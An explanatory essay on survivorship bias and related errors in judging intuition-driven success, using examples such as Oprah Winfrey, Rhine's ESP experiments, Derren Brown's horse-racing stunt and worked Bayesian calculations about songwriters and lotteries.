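# Survivorship bias in judging intuition-driven success: why one winner says little about a strategy's expected value

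## The inference from one winner to a method

Survivorship bias is the error of judging everyone who tried something by those who passed some selection, without allowing for those who did not. The selection can be physical, as when only some ships get back to port, or a matter of attention, as when journalists interview the founder whose company grew and never hear of the founders whose companies closed. The error is common in judging ways of making decisions. Somebody trusts their intuition, meaning a judgement reached without deliberate, stated reasoning, and becomes rich or famous. People who hear the story conclude that trusting one's intuition works.

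The conclusion might be true, because some people do have good intuitions and a success is usually at least weak evidence for the method used. But one winner's story leaves out most of what a listener needs to estimate the method's average result, especially how many others tried it and what they lost.

### Oprah Winfrey and the energy of the universe

Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, argued over one such case. Luke Muehlhauser's *Explicit and tacit rationality* (2013) discusses Oprah Winfrey, the American talk-show host, who attributes success to finding work you love, offering it to others as a service, working hard, and "allowing the energy of the universe to lead you". Winfrey grew up in Mississippi, so poor that she wore dresses made of potato sacks, and was pregnant at 14. She became the youngest news anchor in the history of a Nashville television station, hosted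 shows in Baltimore, then moved to Chicago, where her talk show went from last to first in the ratings within months. She later became the first black woman billionaire.

Muehlhauser thinks Winfrey's theory about the energy of the universe is pseudoscience, but he takes her career as evidence of an ability he calls tacit rationality. He argues that to climb that far, she had to make thousands of fairly good decisions, guess the consequences of her actions fairly accurately and correct her mistakes quickly. He suspects that people with this ability often give silly explanations of their own success. Several readers replied that he had overlooked survivorship bias and the part that risk-taking plays in great fortunes.

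A bolder admirer would credit the theory too, or at least its everyday version, which is to go where your feelings point. Written out, that inference runs:

1. Winfrey used the method: she let her intuition lead her.
2. Winfrey succeeded.
3. The method caused her success.
4. The method would do the same for other people.
5. So the method is worth adopting.

Premise 1 rests on how Winfrey says she makes decisions. A person can sincerely report following a feeling when years of practice have taught her what audiences like. One of Muehlhauser's readers had also heard that Winfrey made her show more positive because people were asking for that. To tell whether a winner's intuition is trained skill or a story told afterwards, we need to know when anyone's intuition becomes reliable.

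Nobody disputes premise 2, that she succeeded, but her success is also the reason anyone is discussing her. If she had stayed an obscure local presenter, no forum would be quoting her views on the universe. The selection procedure, meaning the process that determined which case the listener heard about, was always going to pick a success. This raises the questions of how much evidence a success provides once the listener knows how it was selected, and whether people adjust for this in practice.

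Premise 3, that the method caused the success, depends on how Winfrey's chances with the method compare with her chances without it. If a talented, hard-working presenter would have done about as well by consulting market research, her success is hardly evidence for following one's feelings. If her success came down to luck, her advice is no better than a lottery winner's advice on picking numbers, though how far that analogy holds is disputed.

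Premise 4, that the method would work for others, depends on how many people followed their feelings into broadcasting and failed. The story leaves these people out, so someone has to find, or at least estimate, their number.

Even if premise 4 is true, the conclusion does not follow without a further step, because methods have costs. Suppose a method raised a person's chance of making a billion dollars tenfold, from one in ten million to one in a million. The improvement would be worth only $900 on average to each person who tried it, so anyone who gave up a steady salary for it would expect to lose money.

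### The terms

Suppose 1,000 people leave salaried jobs to open a restaurant because the idea feels right. Ten of them end up $2,000,000 ahead, and the other 990 lose $50,000 each.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy (or method) | A repeatable way of choosing that many people could adopt | Open a restaurant if the idea feels right |
| Entrants | Everyone who tried the strategy, whatever became of them | All 1,000 |
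| Winner | An entrant whose success made them visible to others | One of the ten, on a magazine cover |
| Base rate | The share of a relevant group that succeeds, known before looking at the individual case | 10 in 1,000, or 1% |
| Reference class | The group whose base rate one applies to a case | People who open restaurants on a feeling, as opposed to everyone who opens one |
| Expected value | The average result over all entrants: each possible gain or loss multiplied by its probability, then added up | 0.01 × $2,000,000 − 0.99 × $50,000 = −$29,500 |
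| Survivorship bias | Judging all entrants by those who came through a selection, without allowing for the rest | Reading the ten interviews and concluding that the strategy earns $2,000,000 |

The reference class causes more trouble than the others. The choice hardly matters in roulette, where a single number comes up on average once in 38 spins. Farnam Street's *Survivorship Bias* uses this example to illustrate a base rate. Winfrey's case has no such obvious group. Among poor girls pregnant at 14, the share who become billionaires is practically zero. Among hosts whose show already leads the ratings in Chicago, it is still small but much larger. Muehlhauser starts with the potato sacks Winfrey wore as a child, which makes her success look more remarkable and leaves much more to explain than starting in Chicago would.

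### Three neighbouring errors

Survivorship bias often occurs alongside three other mistakes, and one business decision can show how they differ. A café owner signs a lease on a second shop because the street feels right. Her accountant, who has the same information, estimates that the shop has a 30% chance of making a profit and will lose money on average. Two years later, the shop is thriving.

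A trade magazine profiles the owner, and a reader concludes that expanding on a feeling usually pays. This is survivorship bias, because the reader overlooks café owners who had the same feeling and have since closed. The owner's brother says the feeling must have produced the profit, since it came first. He is mistaking sequence for cause (*post hoc ergo propter hoc*), an error that doesn't depend on what happened to other owners. The profit may have come from something else, such as a college opening across the road. The accountant now recalls thinking that the odds were about even. This is hindsight bias, because knowing the result has changed the probability he believes he saw beforehand. The owner's business partner remembers the 30% correctly and still accepts it, but calls the lease a good decision because it paid off. This is outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out instead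 of by what the decider knew at the time.

A judge who learns that a gamble succeeded may revise the odds, so an experiment has to separate this hindsight bias from outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, did so by stating the odds. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would ease the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. His physician went ahead with it. Students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the man survived and −0.05 when they read that he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, they rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher 9% of the time. Seven of the eight students questioned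 afterwards said that the outcome should not count, but their ratings showed the bias anyway.

Students judging a medical case might suspect that the physician knew something more, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated this choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

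The last of Baron and Hershey's five experiments comes closest to copying a winner. They asked 111 members of a university class on thinking and decision making to imagine a fellow student choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with $20 each if the card was red. One deck was half red, and the make-up of the other, the "mystery" deck, was unknown. In one version the fellow student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. When both draws won, 13 of the class became more willing to let that person choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When both lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less. But a red card from the mystery deck is a reason to stay with it, so switching was the better decision only after a black card. Those who changed their minds therefore mostly favored the student who had made the worse decision and won. The direction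 of the effect was the same in all five experiments, but its size outside the classroom is uncertain, because the choices were imagined, the sums were small, and about half the class did not change its mind either way.

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes relevant. If a judge cannot tell what the decision-maker knew, a good result is some evidence that the decision-maker knew something. Results also help people estimate odds they are unsure of, as repeated draws from the mystery deck would. Both points help Winfrey. Nobody else knows what she had noticed about Chicago audiences before she moved there, so her rise in the ratings is legitimate evidence, though of uncertain strength, that she had noticed something.

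Poker players call outcome bias "resulting". In *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), the statistician Mark Otto sorts cases by whether the decision was good or bad and whether the outcome was good or bad. He calls a bad decision with a good outcome "dumb luck" and considers it the most damaging of the four combinations, because the decision is rewarded before anyone notices the fault. The professional player Annie Duke belonged to a group whose members tried to avoid resulting by describing difficult hands to one another without revealing what they had done or who had won.

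### From Diagoras to Rhine's card-guessers

People complained about missing failures long before the term "survivorship bias" existed. Cicero tells of Diagoras, a Greek with a reputation for atheism, whose companion showed him temple pictures of people who had escaped shipwreck as proof that the gods care for human beings. Diagoras asked where the pictures were of those who had drowned. Bacon retold the story in the seventeenth century, in *Novum organum scientiarum*, to argue that belief in astrology and dreams persists because people notice the predictions that come true and ignore the failures, which are more common. He made explicit that the drowned had also called on the gods. This improves the argument because it shows that they used the same method as the survivors. But counting them gives only the survival rate of those who prayed. To find out whether praying helped, Diagoras would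 also have needed the survival rate of sailors who did not pray. The usual modern example is Abraham Wald, the statistician who during the Second World War used the damage on returning aircraft to estimate what had brought down the others.

In the 1930s, J. B. Rhine of Duke University tested people for extrasensory perception (ESP), the supposed ability to learn things without using the senses. His subjects guessed the symbols on packs of 25 cards, five each of five symbols, so chance alone gives an average of 5 hits per pack. He tested students and gave further trials to those who did well. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Experimental Parapsychology*, eight "special subjects" eventually contributed thousands of trials. Critics made a version of the same complaint, that anyone who screens enough guessers will find some who look gifted. If every guess has a one-in-five chance, about 17 in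 every 1,000 people with no ability will get 10 or more right on their first pack.

The chemist Irving Langmuir described how such a selection can happen without anybody intending it. In his talk *Extrasensory Perception* (1953), he recalled that his nephew and some friends tried Rhine's cards, scored well above 5 over many evenings and were about to write to Rhine. They kept going a little longer, their average fell to 5, and they never sent the letter. Langmuir also said that Rhine had shown him filing cabinets full of low-scoring tests, done with cards sealed in envelopes, which Rhine had left out of his book because he believed the subjects had scored low to spite him. Langmuir was hostile to Rhine's claims and was recalling events from some twenty years earlier. Tests on fresh subjects are better evidence, and The Skeptical Inquirer (1984) reports that investigators in five psychology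 departments used Rhine's methods on very large samples and found nobody who could beat chance.

Selection does not explain all of Rhine's results, however. In *The First Serious Criticism (of the Duke Experiments)* (1937), Rhine replied that his star subject, Hubert Pearce, had averaged 9.6 hits per pack over his first thousand trials, but only 5.1 when Rhine checked the same calls against cards Pearce had not been trying to guess. A thousand pure guesses should give about 200 hits, give or take a couple of dozen. Pearce had about 384, and Rhine could not have tested and discarded enough subjects to get that score by luck. Some of the statistical attacks on Rhine were also mistaken. *Statistical Problems in ESP Research* (Diaconis, 1978) shows that the probability theorist William Feller accused Rhine's group of bad shuffling because of patterns that well-shuffled packs also produce.

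So something other than luck lay behind Pearce's scores, and the dispute turned to what it was. Martin Gardner, reviewing a sceptical book by the psychologist C. E. M. Hansel in The New York Review of Books in 1966, argued that in Rhine's most respected series Pearce sat unsupervised in a library and could have slipped back to look at the cards through a window over a door. J. G. Pratt, who had handled the cards, replied there that the true floor plan made this impossible. Gardner answered that Pearce could have stood on a chair in the corridor and looked through the window over Pratt's own door, though nobody caught Pearce doing either. Muehlhauser's case for Winfrey leaves a similar question open, because a long run of successes makes pure luck hard to believe but doesn't show which of several causes was at work.

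Diaconis, who was a professional magician as well as a statistician, watched a later ESP performer, whom he calls B.D., at Harvard in 1972 and saw him use sleight of hand. He also noticed that B.D. never said in advance what would count as a success, so in one card test the chance of some impressive coincidence was better than one in eight. B.D. often missed completely, and most of the audience took the misses as a further sign that his powers were real.

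## What one success shows about a method

Most of B.D.'s audience counted both hits and misses as evidence of a gift, which is inconsistent. If a hit makes a gift more likely, a miss must make it less likely, even if only slightly. The same reasoning applies to a method such as following one's gut. Bayes' rule can be used to work out how much, if at all, one person's success should raise a listener's opinion of the method.

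### Revising the odds

The rule is Bayes' theorem, and it is easiest to use with odds in place of probabilities. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% therefore gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. To get back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds. In this form the theorem is a single multiplication:

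odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the method works divided by its probability if the method does not work. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the method works, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however remarkable the evidence seems.

Suppose some songwriters release whichever song feels right. If this method works, 3% of the people who use it get a hit, and if it doesn't, 1% do, the same as songwriters who choose at random. Before hearing any results, a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the method works. These numbers are invented, but they stay fixed from here on, so any change in the listener's estimate comes from what they learn and how they learn it.

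The listener chooses Ana, a songwriter who uses the method, before she has released anything. Ana then gets a hit. That had a 3% chance of happening if the method works and a 1% chance if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds that the method works rise from 0.25 to 0.75, and the probability rises from 20% to 43%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Imagine 1,000 methods like this one, 200 of which work, with one songwriter trying each. The 200 working methods produce 6 hits and the 800 useless ones produce 8, so 6 of the 14 hits, or 43%, come from methods that work. Ana's hit is respectable evidence that the method works, but the method is still probably useless, because useless methods were four times as common to begin with and some of their users get hits too.

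If Ana's song had flopped, the ratio would have been 0.97 ÷ 0.99, about 0.98, and the listener's 20% would have fallen to 19.7%. One flop is almost no evidence about the method, since nearly everybody flops whether it works or not.

### Hearing that somebody succeeded

Most listeners choose nobody in advance. They hear about a hit after it has happened, and if Ana's song had flopped they would have heard about somebody else's. Say that N songwriters used the method, and the listener learns only that at least one of them had a hit. If the method works, each songwriter has a 97% chance of failing, so the chance that all N fail is 0.97 multiplied by itself N times, or 0.97^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is the remainder, 1 − 0.97^N. For a method that does not work, 0.99 takes the place of 0.97, and the likelihood ratio is

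(1 − 0.97^N) ÷ (1 − 0.99^N)

This is 3 with one songwriter, as it was for Ana. It falls to 2.75 with 10 songwriters, 1.50 with 100, and 1.00004 with 1,000.

The ratio falls towards 1 because both chances approach certainty as the number of songwriters grows. Among 100 songwriters, a working method produces at least one hit 95% of the time, and a useless method does so 63% of the time. Among 1,000, the chance that a useless method produces no hits is only about 1 in 23,000. The listener was almost certain to hear of a hit either way, so hearing of one barely helps them tell a good method from a useless one.

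Smart Bear's *Business Advice Plagued by Survivor Bias* (2009), a post on a blog for company founders, describes a thought experiment to test whether some people are "heady", meaning that their coins land heads more often than chance predicts. A thousand people each flip a coin ten times, and a woman called Margaret gets ten heads. With fair coins, the chance that Margaret in particular would do this is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 would is 62%. Ten more flips would test whether Margaret has a gift. Because she was picked before those flips, another ten heads would be strong evidence that she does.

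The blogger, who had started three successful companies by 2009, asks whether the same might be true of business success and says that this record gives readers no reason to expect a fourth. A note added in 2023 reports the fourth, a firm with 200,000 customers. This was much better evidence than the first three companies for anyone who had read the post in 2009, because they had picked out the blogger before the result was known. It is weaker evidence for a reader who first found the blog in 2023, because if the fourth company had failed, the blogger might not have kept enough of an audience for a newcomer to find the post.

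A success in a large crowd can still be evidence for a method if chance alone would rarely produce one in a crowd of that size. If a songwriter's chance of a hit were 3 in 100,000 with a working method and 1 in 100,000 with a useless one, a crowd of 1,000 songwriters using the useless method would hardly ever contain a hit, and a crowd using the working method would be 2.97 times as likely to contain one. Discarded subjects could not explain Hubert Pearce's card-guessing scores for the same reason, since chance would hardly ever produce such scores even among many subjects. If a useless method never produced a hit at all, one genuine hit in a crowd of any size would prove that the method works.

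### Hearing the full count

Now suppose the listener learns that 100 songwriters used the method and exactly one had a hit. For either kind of method, the chance of exactly one hit is 100 (the number of people who could have had it) times the chance of one success times the chance of 99 failures. The 100 cancels, which leaves a ratio of

(0.03 ÷ 0.01) × (0.97 ÷ 0.99)^99 = 3 × 0.133 = 0.40

The one hit triples the odds that the method works, as it did when the listener had chosen Ana. Each flop then multiplies them by about 0.98, and the 99 flops together multiply them by 0.133. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.10, and the probability that the method works falls from 20% to 9%. This is because a working method should have produced about three hits in 100 attempts, compared with about one for a useless method.

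| What the listener learns | Chance if the method works | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the method works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | | 20% |
| Ana, whom the listener chose in advance, had a hit | 3% | 1% | 3 | 43% |
| Somebody among 10 had a hit | 26% | 10% | 2.75 | 41% |
| Somebody among 100 had a hit | 95% | 63% | 1.50 | 27% |
| Somebody among 1,000 had a hit | almost 100% | 99.996% | 1.00 | 20% |
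| Exactly 1 of 100 had a hit | 15% | 37% | 0.40 | 9% |

Ana's hit could be the basis for every row except the first. Depending on what else the listener knows, the hit can more than double their confidence in the method, leave it unchanged or halve it.

At these rates, it takes 54 flops to offset the evidence from one hit. If 100 songwriters had produced two hits, the ratio would be 1.22, slightly in the method's favor. Three hits would raise the ratio to 3.73 and the probability that the method works to 48%. Three hits is exactly what a working method should produce, but this listener would still be undecided because they started out doubtful.

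The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so that one songwriter's hit does not change another's chances. Real attempts often succeed or fail together. If a fashion for ballads put all 100 songs in the charts or kept all of them out, the 100 songwriters would amount to a single attempt, and "somebody succeeded" would keep its ratio of 3 however many people took part. Competition for a fixed number of chart places would have the opposite effect, because each hit would lower the other songs' chances. The calculation also assumes that everyone who uses a method has the same success rate, which ignores differences in skill. And it treats N as known, although in practice it has to be estimated.

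### Who would have been in the story otherwise

One objection is that a magazine reader learns that Ana in particular had a hit, not just that somebody did, and should use the more specific fact. For Ana alone, the ratio is 3.

The objection is correct that specific evidence should not be thrown away, and that evidence includes the magazine's choice to write about Ana. Suppose the magazine prints one profile, of a songwriter picked at random from those with hits. All 100 songwriters are alike beforehand, so the chance that Ana gets the profile is one hundredth of the chance that anybody does. This is true whether or not the method works, so the hundredths cancel and the ratio is 1.50, the same as if the reader had heard only that somebody succeeded.

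The reader and the listener who chose Ana in advance came to her through different selection procedures. The philosopher Darren Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, calls a procedure random if every member of a population has the same chance of ending up in the sample, and biased towards a property if only members with that property can. In an example he borrows from the physicist Arthur Eddington, somebody catches fish in a lake and finds that all of them are longer than six inches. They are about to conclude that the lake has no smaller fish when they learn that the holes in the net let anything smaller escape. The same catch is now much weaker evidence about the lake.

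A success story can still be evidence for a method even if the publisher prints only successes. A caveat in Bradley's notes describes a procedure that picks one object at random and reports nothing if the object lacks the desired property. This procedure is biased by his definition, but it does not behave like the net. Bradley sets it aside as irrelevant to his topic, but newspapers can work this way. For example, a local paper might follow one songwriter from the town and print her story only if she has a hit. The chance that the story appears is 3% if the method works and 1% if it does not, so the ratio is still 3. The magazine also prints only successes, but it would have replaced Ana with another winner if her song had flopped. When somebody hears a success story, it therefore helps to ask whether they would have heard much the same story about somebody else if this person had failed.

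### The woman who won five races

Derren Brown's *The System*, broadcast in Britain by Channel 4 in February 2008, shows a selection procedure used on real people. Brown, an illusionist, sent anonymous emails to Khadisha, a single mother from London, naming the winner of a horse race 24 hours ahead. The horse won. His next tip was also correct, and she began to place bets and film herself winning. After five correct tips, she borrowed money she could not afford to lose and gathered £4,000 for a sixth race.

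Shakeshaft's *Derren Brown*, an online guide to Brown's television specials, describes how Brown gave Khadisha five winning horse-racing tips in a row. He contacted 7,776 people, divided them into six groups and gave each group a different horse in a six-horse race. He then repeated this with the 1,296 people whose horse had won, which left 216 people with two correct tips, then 36 with three and six with four. Those six came to Newbury racecourse and each backed a different horse, and Khadisha's won. Her sixth tip was no better than a guess, and that horse lost. Brown told her that he had changed his mind when placing the bet and backed the winner, and she went home with £13,000. According to the programme, everyone who lost in the first four races had been offered a refund.

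Viewers who knew only about Khadisha saw five correct predictions in a row. A tipster who guesses with a one-in-six chance in each race would manage that once in 7,776 attempts on average. But Brown had arranged for somebody to get five winners whichever horses came in, so her streak was no evidence of an ability to predict races. Brown compared her faith in the System to a patient's faith in an alternative therapy that seems to have worked for them but does no good in tests on large groups.

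The programme also shows Brown tossing a coin and getting ten heads in a row, which he later reveals took more than nine hours of filming. With a fair coin it takes 2,046 tosses on average to get ten heads in a row, so anyone who keeps filming long enough can do it. Spiegelhalter, in *Why Do People Find Probability Unintuitive and Difficult?*, uses the clip to show how hard it is to interpret a remarkable piece of evidence "without knowing what you are not seeing". Leaving out Brown's earlier failed attempts has the same effect as leaving out the 7,775 other people's failures in the races.

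### What the winner should think

Khadisha, however, saw her own results and would have seen them even if her horses had lost, so hers was not a selected case. Ana likewise could learn how her song did without a magazine picking her out. Her likelihood ratio is 3, and she is right to raise the probability that the method works from 20% to 43%. A magazine reader who knows that 100 songwriters used the method is equally right to stop at 27%. It is puzzling that Ana and the reader disagree, since both started at 20% and both know that she had a hit.

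Ana and the reader disagree because the reader also knows that the magazine picked her. The more winners there are, the less likely any one of them is to be profiled. If the method works, Ana should expect about three other songwriters to have hits, and her chance of being picked averages 32%. If it does not work, she should expect about one other, and her chance is 63%. Being picked is therefore half as likely if the method works, which halves her ratio of 3 to the reader's 1.50. When the magazine calls Ana, she learns this fact too, and she should lower her estimate of the chance that the method works from 43% to 27%, because the call is a mild sign that the journalist had few winners to choose from.

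Ana and the reader also agree once both know the full count. If Ana finds out that the other 99 songwriters flopped, she multiplies her ratio of 3 by about 0.98 for each of them and gets 0.40. The reader starts from 1.50 and learns that there was only one hit. Given at least one hit, the chance of exactly one is 15% if the method works and 58% if it does not, so the reader multiplies 1.50 by 0.265 and also gets 0.40. Both now think there is a 9% chance that the method works. If there had been three hits, both would have arrived at 48%.

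Ana's experience is real evidence, but it is evidence from one attempt, and hearing about the other 99 should change her mind as much as anyone's. In practice, people rarely hear about them, partly because each of the 99 songwriters who flopped has little reason to speak out against the method. One flop lowers the probability that it works only from 20% to 19.7%. Together, the 99 flops divide the odds by about 7.5, which more than outweighs the tripling from Ana's hit.

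### The gambler's question

Ana's success despite poor chances is sometimes good reason to infer that a great many songwriters were trying, but this inference can also be a mistake, known as the inverse gambler's fallacy.

In *The inverse gambler's fallacy* (1987), the philosopher Ian Hacking told a story about dice that Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell repeat in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (2022). An onlooker offers a gambler a bet on whether the coming roll is the first of the night or follows many others. The gambler pays a small fee to see the roll before betting. It comes up double six. The gambler says, "Ha, that makes a difference", and bets that there have been quite a few rolls.

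The chance of a double six is 1 in 36 whether this is the first roll or the thousandth, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the gambler has wasted the fee. The ordinary gambler's fallacy is to think that a long run without a double six makes one more likely on the next roll. The inverse version is to infer from a double six that many rolls came before it.

Hacking thought the gambler confused two pieces of evidence. Learning that someone rolled a double six at some point in the evening would be a reason to believe there had been many rolls, but learning that this particular roll was a double six is not. Bradley also thinks the gambler is wrong, but for a different reason. He thinks the mistake depends on how the gambler came to see this roll, and he argues for this by changing only that part of the story.

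Suppose someone will throw a pair of dice either once or a million times, and you do not know which. In Hacking's version, you walk in just before a throw and see a double six. You would have seen that throw whatever its result, so you have learned nothing about the number of throws. In a variation by P. J. McGrath, you take a nap and ask someone to wake you only if a double six comes up. They wake you, and you see one. The chance of this was 1 in 36 if there was only one throw, and practically 1 if there were a million. The evidence favors a million throws by 36 to 1, so if you began by thinking the two equally likely, you should now be 97% sure of the million. In both versions you have a fact about one particular throw, so the specificity of that fact cannot be what prevents the inference in Hacking's.

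Bradley gives a smaller example with an urn. A fair coin decides whether it holds one ball or two, and further tosses decide whether each ball is big or small. If a ball comes out through a hole that only small balls fit through, the probability that the urn held two balls rises from 50% to 60%, because the chance of it containing a small ball is 3/4 with two balls and 1/2 with one. If the hole is wide enough for any ball, a small one comes out half the time in either case, so the probability stays at 50%.

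The songwriters fit this pattern. The table compares two listeners. One chose Ana in advance, and the other hears about whoever succeeds.

| How the listener learns of the hit | Likelihood ratio for "the method works" | Likelihood ratio for "100 people tried it", as against one |
|---|---|---|
| The listener chose Ana in advance | 3 | 1 |
| The listener hears of whoever succeeds | 1.50 if 100 people tried | 63 if the method does not work |

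The figure of 63 is the 63.4% chance that at least one of 100 songwriters gets a hit divided by the 1% chance that a lone songwriter does. When we hear about people because they succeeded, a success is weak evidence for their method but strong evidence that many people tried. Readers of a magazine profile of a successful songwriter can therefore reasonably infer that many others must have tried. Inferring this from the success of a friend who has always planned to release one song would be the inverse gambler's fallacy.

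Another philosopher, Roger White, added a variation that matches the position of a winner. You are one of an unknown number of sleepers. Each sleeper has a partner who rolls two dice, and you wake only if your own partner rolls a double six. If you wake, you learn nothing about how many other sleepers there are, because their partners' rolls could not have woken you. Likewise, Ana cannot infer from her own hit that many others tried the method.

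But an observer may have other evidence that there are many rolls. Bradley imagines a laboratory with a million people on its list, each matched with one possible roll. If the dice will be rolled only once, the laboratory brings in only the person matched with that roll, and if they will be rolled a million times, it brings in everyone. Being invited is therefore strong evidence for a million rolls, even before any dice are rolled.

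Khadisha's five winning horse tips could have come from a tipster with a perfect system who emailed one stranger, or from a trickster who emailed 7,776 strangers and covered every combination of horses. Her five wins are 7,776 times more probable if the tipster has a perfect system, but the trickster was 7,776 times more likely to write to her in the first place. The two factors cancel exactly, so her odds on a perfect system over a trickster should be the same as before the first email arrived. This assumes that the owner of a real system would share it with only one stranger. If he shared it with thousands, her wins would count fully as evidence for the system, but so many people would then be winning that the bookmakers would probably notice.

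The dispute between Hacking and his critics began with cosmology. Life seems to need physical constants within a narrow range, and some people conclude that there are many universes with different constants. Hacking thought this inference was the gambler's mistake. Bradley likens us to the napper, since we could only have observed a universe that permits life. Klaas Landsman, in *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015), sides with Hacking. Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, notes that people agree on the right answer for Bradley's urn but disagree about whether the urn is a good model of our situation. Friederich suggests that accepted standards of reasoning may not be able to settle that disagreement. Isaacs and colleagues argue that all the leading theories about evidence of one's own place in the world do support many universes.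 Songwriters and racing tips are simpler cases, because one can usually ask how the story came to be told.

### Estimating how long the dice have been rolling

Real people make the same mistake as Hacking's gambler. In *The retrospective gambler's fallacy*, Oppenheimer and Monin (2009) asked 108 Stanford undergraduates to imagine entering a room and seeing a man flip a coin five times. Some read that all five flips came up heads, and others that three were heads and two were tails. The students then guessed how many times he had flipped the coin before they came in. The guesses averaged 16.2 among those who read about five heads and 8.7 among the others. The five flips carry no information about how many came before, so the two averages should have been about the same.

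In a second study, 80 students imagined passing a man rolling dice in a casino. Those who read that he had rolled three 6s guessed that he had already rolled 34.2 times on average. The average was 10.6 for two 6s with two dice, and 3.2 for two 6s and a 3 with three dice. Two 6s on two dice are twice as likely as two 6s and a 3 on three, so the students' guesses did not follow the true probabilities. They guessed that he had rolled more times when the result looked less random to them. Oppenheimer and Monin also asked 31 visitors to the Princeton student center to judge both a roll of three 6s and a roll of 2, 4 and 5. The average guess was 20.4 for the three 6s and 12.7 for the other roll, but half of the participants gave the same answer for both, which suggests that many people avoid the error when they can compare the two.

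Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychological findings with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. The dice result was one of the ten that replicated consistently.

Oppenheimer and Monin suggest that people swap a hard question for an easier one. People can't know how many times the man rolled before they arrived, so they estimate how long it would take to roll three 6s. In a simulation, half of the runs produced three 6s within 150 throws of three dice. That would be a sensible starting point if the man had kept rolling until he got them and then called people in, as in McGrath's story of the napper. But the students were told that they had just happened to walk past.

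A third study used everyday stories, such as one about a man who buys a guitar at a yard sale and finds that it is worth a lot of money in one version and out of tune in the other. In 11 of the 15 stories, participants who read the rarer ending gave a higher average guess of how often the person had done the same thing before. The median guess was 150 earlier tickets for a man who wins the lottery and 11 for a man who doesn't.

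These answers are harder to call mistakes. A person who fishes often may well be better at catching large fish, and regular lottery players buy more tickets, so they make up a larger share of the winners in the newspaper than of people in general. A participant who read the story as that kind of news had a reason to guess high. The coin and the casino dice are cleaner evidence of a fallacy, because the observer arrives by chance and earlier outcomes cannot affect later ones.

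Oppenheimer and Monin also think the error may lead people to assume that someone who had a rare, lucky success worked towards it for a long time and therefore deserved it. They did not test this. If they are right, readers of Ana's profile will tend to credit her with years of earlier attempts, although most of the attempts behind the story were other people's.

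## The lottery analogy and its limits

People who distrust success stories often compare them to lottery wins. A lottery winner may have dreamed the winning numbers, but hardly anyone concludes that dreams are a good way to pick numbers, or even that buying the ticket was wise. The founder who got rich on a hunch seems to deserve the same treatment. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Winning a jackpot does not make buying the ticket a good decision.
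2. A success that came from following one's gut is like a jackpot.
3. So it does not make following one's gut a good decision.

Anyone who rejects outcome bias should accept premise 1, since an ordinary lottery ticket loses money on average. The argument therefore depends on premise 2.

A lottery win has two features that other successes may share. The ticket costs more than it pays out on average, and the buyer's way of choosing numbers doesn't affect the chance of winning, so copying the winner's method won't help anyone else win. A success based on intuition might have both features, one of them or neither.

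### A hundred lucky managers

Suppose a manager pays $500 to roll a fair die once, and receives $1,000 for a six and nothing for any other number. The expected value of the bet is 1/6 × $1,000 − $500, or about −$333.

Suppose 600 managers take the bet because they have a good feeling about it. About 100 of them roll a six and win $500 each. The other 500 lose $500 each, so the group loses about $200,000 overall. A business magazine then interviews one of the 100 winners, who says he has learned to trust his intuition. He did have a good feeling and he did make money, but the 500 losers had the same feeling.

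The manager's interview is even weaker evidence than Ana's magazine profile. A fair die shows a six one time in six whatever the manager feels, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Even someone who had picked this manager before the roll would have learned nothing about intuition from the result.

If the 100 winners keep betting, about 17 will roll a second six and about three of those will roll a third, but those three streaks will be as uninformative as Khadisha's.

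The bet costs so much that even a manager whose intuition tripled the chance of winning, from one in six to one in two, would only break even.

### A world where only lottery winners are rich

In a thought experiment from online debate about rationality, the only way to become very rich is to win the lottery, and tickets pay out less on average than they cost. Sensible people who don't enjoy gambling for its own sake buy no tickets, so every very rich person in this world made a bad decision.

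Suppose 1,000 people in a town spend $1,000 each on lottery tickets, and the lottery keeps half the money and pays the other $500,000 to one of them. The winner ends up $499,000 ahead and the other 999 lose $1,000 each, so the buyers lose $500 on average. Another 1,000 people buy nothing and lose nothing. The winner, now the richest person in town, would tell others to buy tickets to get rich, and it would be true that nobody there got that rich without buying them. A method can be necessary for great success and still leave the people who use it worse off on average.

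The thought experiment shows that this is possible, but not that our world works this way. The analogy can also mislead people into thinking that only luck, crime or inheritance makes people rich. Participants in the debate replied that someone who believes this will underrate education, hard work and sensible risks.

If one neighbor wins the lottery, you have no reason to change your view of it, because you already expected somebody to win. But if everyone else on your street wins within a year, you have probably misunderstood something about the lottery. Your decision not to buy a ticket may have been right given what you knew, but you now have reason to find out why so many people are winning.

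### How careers and companies differ from lotteries

Lotteries publish their odds, but nobody publishes the odds of succeeding with a restaurant opened on a hunch. We can therefore learn something about those odds from one restaurant's success, as the listener who had chosen Ana in advance did from her hit. This makes a gut-driven success better evidence than a jackpot. But unknown odds also make it easier to be wrong about a method. A lottery's accounts show how much all the players spent and how much they got back, and no one keeps such accounts for people who act on hunches.

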